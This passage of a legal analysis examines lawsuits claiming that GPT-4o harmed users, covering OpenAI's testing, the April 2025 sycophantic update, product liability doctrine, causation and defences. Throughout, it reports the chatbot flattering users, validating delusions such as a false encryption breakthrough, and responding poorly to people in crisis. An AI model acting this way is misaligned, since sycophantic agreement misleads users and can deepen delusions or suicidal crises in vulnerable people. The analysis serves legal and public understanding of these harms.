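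The complaints attribute the compressed testing to unnamed "reports". Several of their quotations match a July 2024 Washington Post article, which the Sun Journal republished. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The article confirms that the tests took a single week, despite employees' objections. It does not say that they would otherwise have taken months, and it mentions neither Gemini nor any decision by Altman to overrule staff.

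The word "squeezed" came from a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, the group that tests for catastrophic risks. The complaints quote the word, and the remark that this was not the best way to do it. They leave out that the same person called the week sufficient to complete the tests. The representative also said that:

- the team had held dry runs in the weeks before and had booked human evaluators in several cities;
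- company leaders had agreed in April that, if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

OpenAI denied to the newspaper that it had cut corners. According to the Sun Journal text, its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, acknowledged that staff had found the launch stressful and promised more time for testing in future. The representative said of the schedule, "Let's not do it again", and nothing here shows that it was a good one. But this account does not describe a company that skipped its tests.

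The resignations are also weaker evidence than the plaintiffs suggest. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, did leave within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever's departure became public the day after the launch, but he had been absent from the company since Altman's reinstatement the previous November. The plaintiffs also quote William Saunders on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February 2024 and was describing a pattern he had seen before then.

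OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, gives a longer timetable for another part of the testing. More than 100 outside testers worked with versions of the model from early March until late June, starting two months before the launch and finishing six weeks after it. The card also helps the plaintiffs by showing that OpenAI had some notice of the danger by the summer of 2024, well before any of the injuries in these suits. It reported that some early testers had used language suggesting that they were forming a connection with the model, and it called for more study of emotional reliance.

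### From the launch to the injuries

Even if the plaintiffs prove all their claims about the launch, they still have to connect it to injuries that occurred a year later. Their petition dates the injuries in all the cases to April 2025 or after, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o a good deal between the launch and then.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | Model Spec replaces the older refusal rule |
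| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| September 2024 | OpenAI introduces memory through GPT-4o, according to a later suit |
| 12 February 2025 | Model Spec takes self-harm off the disallowed list |
| April 2025 | OpenAI extends the memory feature |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Sycophantic update goes out |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts to withdraw it |

The September date comes from PPC Land's *Mother sues OpenAI*, a report on that later suit. By May 2025, besides the changes in the table, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each with new training. The petition's claim that all the cases involve "the same version" of the product is therefore hard to take literally.

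The tests that OpenAI rushed in May 2024 were also unsuited to catching these faults, because they covered catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Another month of the same tests would probably have revealed nothing about flattery. A year later, with no reported rush, OpenAI still released a sycophantic update because it had no deployment test for sycophancy. The Shamblin complaint also mixes the two periods when it blames the hurried launch for contradictory instructions in the Model Spec, then criticises the "take extra care" wording, which by Edelson PC's account dates from nine months after the launch.

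The April update alone is not enough to support the plaintiffs' claims, because it was fully in service for only about three days. Brooks's conversations about pi began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it, and Shamblin's crisis came in June and July. Joe Ceccanti was already a very heavy user by mid-March. The plaintiffs need to show that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic both before the update and after its withdrawal.

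They have some evidence for this. The high rates of agreement that Steven Adler measured in one of Brooks's conversations date from after the withdrawal. OpenAI has also admitted that it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its pre-deployment checks. A claim that OpenAI kept updating a popular product without testing for a risk it knew about seems considerably stronger than the claim about one hurried week. The launch could still matter if documents show that it set the pattern for later testing, such as the reliance on single prompts.

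### What OpenAI said and changed

On the day of the filing, OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking". It said it trained ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support.

Ten days earlier, on 27 October 2025, the company had published estimates of how often such conversations occur. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Tech Justice Law Project applied the first two percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people and more than a million, respectively. It wrongly describes the first group as including people with acute suicidal ideation. The estimates cover users who showed signs of distress,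 whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. With so many users, some would be in crisis whatever the chatbot did.

OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians to define good and bad responses, and it used those definitions to measure conversations on its service. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the figures a lot. It claimed that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the category. When clinicians compared the two models directly, they found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. That supports OpenAI's claim of improvement, but it also means that GPT-4o did markedly worse than a model the same company could build soon afterwards.

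Adler answered the next day in a New York Times essay. He argued that the public needed proof, not just the company's word, and that OpenAI had not shown how the rates had changed over the preceding months. Without earlier figures, outsiders could not tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

Some of OpenAI's later safeguards resemble what the plaintiffs are asking for. In August 2025, the company added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In September, it introduced parental controls, which let a small team review signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats and notify the parents. If Lacey's account had been linked to a parent's, this review might have produced the alert his father says never came. The parental controls would not have applied to the other six, who were all adults.

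OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. Altman wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake, and remarked on how strongly some users were attached to particular models. In the same period he wrote that if a user was fragile and prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that". GPT-4o was still available when the plaintiffs sued in November, which Brooks objects to in the complaint. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, again over users' protests. The company said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which at ChatGPT's size is hundreds of thousands of people.

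## Whether a chatbot's design can be a legal defect

OpenAI has admitted a good deal about GPT-4o's sycophancy, but an admitted fault is not necessarily a legal defect. Strict liability applies to products, not services, and OpenAI called ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If Judge Schulman accepts that description, the plaintiffs lose their strict-liability claims and have to prove negligence instead.

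### Product or service

In SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, Morgan Mitruka of the California Constitution Center explains why the law distinguishes products from services. Factory goods reached buyers through middlemen, so buyers could not judge the goods' safety and had no contract with the maker. California's courts responded by making manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, reasoning that manufacturers could best prevent the injuries and spread the cost. People who buy a service usually deal with the provider directly, so courts left services to the law of negligence.

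The fullest reasoning in support of OpenAI's side comes from a Los Angeles judge's 2023 ruling on product claims against the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The judge held that social media platforms are services because nobody can touch them, and wrote that applying product law to them would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". The judge also rejected both tests for a design defect because everyone uses social media differently. That argument is, if anything, stronger for ChatGPT, because it writes each reply for one person.

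OpenAI can also cite Jacobs v. Meta, in which another California trial court found in March 2023 that Facebook is "more akin to a service than a product" because it is a platform that connects its users. That reasoning applies poorly to ChatGPT, which did not connect Allan Brooks with anyone.

The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI made deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these are product defects. They can borrow a further argument from Mitruka, who says that a personalised feed is only the output of a social media platform, while the software behind it is the same for every user. OpenAI likewise supplies one model to hundreds of millions of people, and no employee decides what to tell a particular user. (Mitruka relies in several places on a 2023 law review article by Bergman, the plaintiffs' lawyer, so the essay is not an independent voice.)

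In 2023, a federal court in Northern California declined to decide whether social media platforms as a whole are products and instead considered the disputed features one by one. Features such as parental controls, limits on session length and beauty filters could qualify as products because people use them much as they use tangible goods. Under that approach, ChatGPT's memory and its missing crisis alerts look like good candidates. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it is a tendency that runs through the text, not a feature anyone can switch on or off.

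The ruling closest to the cases against OpenAI came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit that the same lawyers filed against Character.AI in 2024. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product claims, because they concerned specific design features. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court allowed claims about defaults, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards, but not claims about ideas or expression.

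Sycophancy involves both design and speech, because OpenAI's training choices produced it but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words. The plaintiffs will have a stronger case if they challenge the training choices rather than individual replies.

### What binds the San Francisco court

None of these rulings binds Schulman. Jacobs came from a trial court, and *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023) quotes a California appeals court as saying that a written trial-court ruling "has no precedential value". State judges may find a federal court's reading of California law persuasive, but they need not follow it, and Garcia is a Florida case. An appeals court may never review Garcia, because the judge refused in July 2025 to allow an early appeal, and Michigan Public (2026) reported in April 2026 that the case was in settlement talks.

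Published decisions of California appeals courts would bind Schulman, but few deal with anything like a chatbot. The closest is probably Hardin v. PDX (2014), in which the defendant failed to defeat a claim that a software program, as opposed to the information it produced, was a defective product. In Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric (1985), the court treated electricity as a product, so a product need not be tangible. But Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service. The California decision Ayanian cites for this is a 1984 tax dispute about software on punch cards, which is weak support in an injury case.

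Some judges have declined to decide early in a case whether an app is a product or a service. In Neville v. Snap (2024), parents sued over children who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat. The Los Angeles judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and would not resolve it on a demurrer. McLaughlin let a strict-liability claim against Uber proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged that its app was a product, and the court had to accept that allegation at that stage. Since the judge in the 2023 social media ruling did decide the point on a demurrer, Schulman could either do the same or leave it for later.

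### If the plaintiffs lose on this point

A negligence claim can succeed even if the thing that caused the harm is not legally a product, as the social media litigation shows. The 2023 ruling kept the product claims in K.G.M. v. Meta from the jury, but in March 2026 the jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. A New Mexico verdict the same month also went against the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

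These verdicts bind no other court, and they concern feeds and notifications, not conversation. But they show that jurors will accept a design as a cause of psychological harm. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August did not resolve the legal question, though Bernard and Hendrix think it may have encouraged the states to pursue OpenAI.

The court in Jacobs dismissed a claim for negligent design, and the seven suits mostly frame their negligence claims the same way, as negligent design and negligent failure to warn. A judge who followed Jacobs could dismiss those claims too. The plaintiffs would then probably have to restate them as ordinary negligence, relying on the same facts. That would make OpenAI's conduct even more important, including its failure to test for sycophancy before the April 2025 update.

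### Testing sycophancy for a defect

If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs can use either of the two tests that the California Supreme Court set out in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). Brooks's conversations in May 2025 are a good example for applying them because he kept asking ChatGPT whether his theory was real.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a court asks whether the design fell below the "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions of its ordinary consumers" (Harcourt v. Tesla, 2026). Brooks could argue that people who ask a computer program to check their reasoning expect it to try, and do not expect it to reassure them more than 50 times. Soelberg's estate similarly argues in its federal suit that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions", according to Daily Journal.

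OpenAI could reply that chatbots are too new, and their uses too varied, for users to share any expectations of them, and that many people want encouragement and know they are getting it. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about warmth in general, but a much weaker one to Brooks's complaint, because he asked a factual question and got a false answer. Zane Shamblin's case falls between the two because his parents object more to the chatbot's affection and acceptance than to false statements.

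The risk-benefit test requires a comparison with some other design. Barker also helps plaintiffs because once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The table sets out how the argument over sycophancy might go, using replies that OpenAI could make but has not made in these suits.

| Question | For Brooks | A possible reply |
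|---|---|---|
| How serious is the danger? | A weeks-long delusion, and in other cases psychiatric hospital stays | Serious, but rare among hundreds of millions of users |
| Was a safer design feasible? | OpenAI changed the model's instructions in one night in April 2025, and GPT-5 later gave fewer undesired responses | OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, and GPT-5 did not yet exist |
| What would users lose? | Little, since a reply can be kind and still correct an error | Some warmth, which many users value, as their protests over GPT-4o showed |

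Feasibility seems the most important row. Brooks needs to show a design that OpenAI could have shipped by May 2025, and the release of a better model in August does not quite prove that one existed. Weighting the reward signals differently, or adding a separate check for delusional conversations, would be closer to what he needs.

Some lawyers doubt that this kind of analysis suits language models, because no programmer wrote the harmful sentence. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses certain words. But Brooks has to show that a different design would probably have answered him differently, which doesn't require him to explain why ChatGPT chose a particular word.

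The parties could test that by replaying his conversation many times on the May 2025 model and on an alternative, then counting how often each produced a reply agreeing that he had broken modern encryption. The difference in rates would be a normal kind of evidence about a design. OpenAI would need to have kept the old model and to provide access to it.

### Proving that ChatGPT caused the harm

Ayanian traces the requirement that a defect be a substantial factor in the injury to the California Supreme Court's decision in Mitchell v. Gonzales (1991). A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so an earlier illness or the person's own act does not automatically defeat a claim. OpenAI pointed to both in Raine. It could make these arguments most strongly in the case of Joshua Enneking, who had suicidal thoughts when he began using ChatGPT, and least strongly against Brooks.

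Whether chatbots can bring on delusions or suicidal crises in anybody is a separate question from whether ChatGPT did so in a particular person. The plaintiffs treat the first question as settled in their petition, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and say that ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The footnotes around that sentence do not establish the claim. They include a pilot study on using chatbots to reduce the psychological burden on young cancer patients, and a 2021 review of brain-imaging studies of schizophrenia, published before ChatGPT existed.

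Better evidence has appeared since 2025, but it stops short of what the plaintiffs need:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' two experiments | Flattering replies make ordinary people surer that they are right in a dispute | Whether flattery can produce a delusion or a suicidal crisis |
| *DelusionEval*'s replayed conversations | Models differ in how they respond to the same troubled conversations | How common the harm is, and whether the chats caused it |
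| OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Many people who may be seriously ill use ChatGPT | How many of them would be ill anyway |
| Clinicians' comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o | Safer replies were achievable | Whether safer replies prevent illness or death |

Of these, the experiments provide the strongest evidence about cause because the researchers controlled which replies people received, but they measured attitudes, not illness. None of the four compared how often psychosis or suicidal behaviour developed in GPT-4o users and in similar people who did not use it.

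Even a good study of that kind would not settle an individual case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in every 100,000 non-users have a first psychotic episode in a year, and 30 in every 100,000 otherwise similar heavy users do. Heavy use would then appear to account for 10 of the 30 cases, but nobody could tell from the study which 10. On those figures alone, a heavy user who fell ill would have a one-in-three chance of being among them, which falls short of "more likely than not". If the rate among heavy users were 50, the chance would be 30 in 50, or 60%, which is above that threshold.

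Besides such figures, a jury could consider the person's health before the chats began, how closely the delusion followed ChatGPT's replies, and the opinions of the doctors who treated the person. Jacob Irwin has a psychiatrist's written view that chatbot interactions probably drove his illness. Brooks has a transcript in which ChatGPT supplied much of the theory, including its name. The families of those who died have a harder task, because they must show that the person would probably have lived if the replies had been different, or at least that the replies contributed substantially to the death.

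### The federal ruling in the Soelberg case

The April 2026 ruling on the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate touches on causation but does not decide it. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit in favour of the state case over his mother's death, citing the Colorado River doctrine, which allows federal courts to defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Judge Seeborg refused, writing that OpenAI and the other defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" on when a court must defer.

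Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes Seeborg's reasons. He wrote that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. The failure-to-warn claims might differ too, because OpenAI may have known about one danger and not the other. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it is defective or whether it caused either death.

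His reasoning still poses a problem for the seven plaintiffs. They say in their petition that the cases have no "appreciable differences" apart from the plaintiffs' ages and the claims they bring. If two deaths in one household can raise different questions about cause and warning, so can Amaurie Lacey's death and Brooks's delusion.

### The other defences

The petition predicts that OpenAI will raise the same defences in every case. So far, what is publicly known of them comes from several different lawsuits:

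| Defence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is a service | OpenAI's filings in the coordinated proceeding, which includes the seven suits |
| The user's own act or earlier illness was the cause | OpenAI's answer in Raine |
| Misuse and breach of the terms of use | OpenAI's answer in Raine |
| OpenAI could not have known and had no duty to warn | A federal suit over a shooting in Florida |
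| Free speech | Garcia, and the Florida shooting suit |
| Section 230 | Commentators' expectations |

In Raine, OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death at least partly on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, PC Gamer reports. OpenAI's policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and the company says he got around the safety features. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

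Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's written ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm and its training of the model to recognise people in crisis both suggest that it did foresee such misuse. The defence might still help OpenAI against Lacey's father, since Lacey gave ChatGPT an innocent explanation for his question. It hardly applies to Brooks, Irwin or Hannah Madden, who allege that they talked to ChatGPT about mathematics, physics and spirituality and believed its replies.

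The argument about knowledge comes from a suit by the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Enneking's mother could reply that her son allegedly spent hours describing his plan to ChatGPT. Courts will then have to decide whether OpenAI knows what a user has typed into ChatGPT if no employee has read it.

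In Garcia, Character.AI argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output is protected speech, so OpenAI can still make the argument in California. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow in the Florida shooting suit has already told the court that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI.

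Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, questioned in an interview with Michigan Public whether liability suits are the right way to regulate speech, even speech that contributes to people's poor choices. The concern applies more to Brooks's demand for an order to stop false and misleading advice than to the demand for an order to alert an emergency contact, because only the first would require a court to police what ChatGPT writes.

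Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars many civil claims against online services for publishing what other people post, and social media companies have used it successfully. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that AI companies will try the same defense but are very unlikely to succeed, because plaintiffs now aim their claims at design features. The plaintiffs can also answer more simply that GPT-4o, not another user, wrote the messages Shamblin and Brooks received. OpenAI could respond that the model learned to write from other people's text, but the messages were new, and OpenAI's training shaped them.
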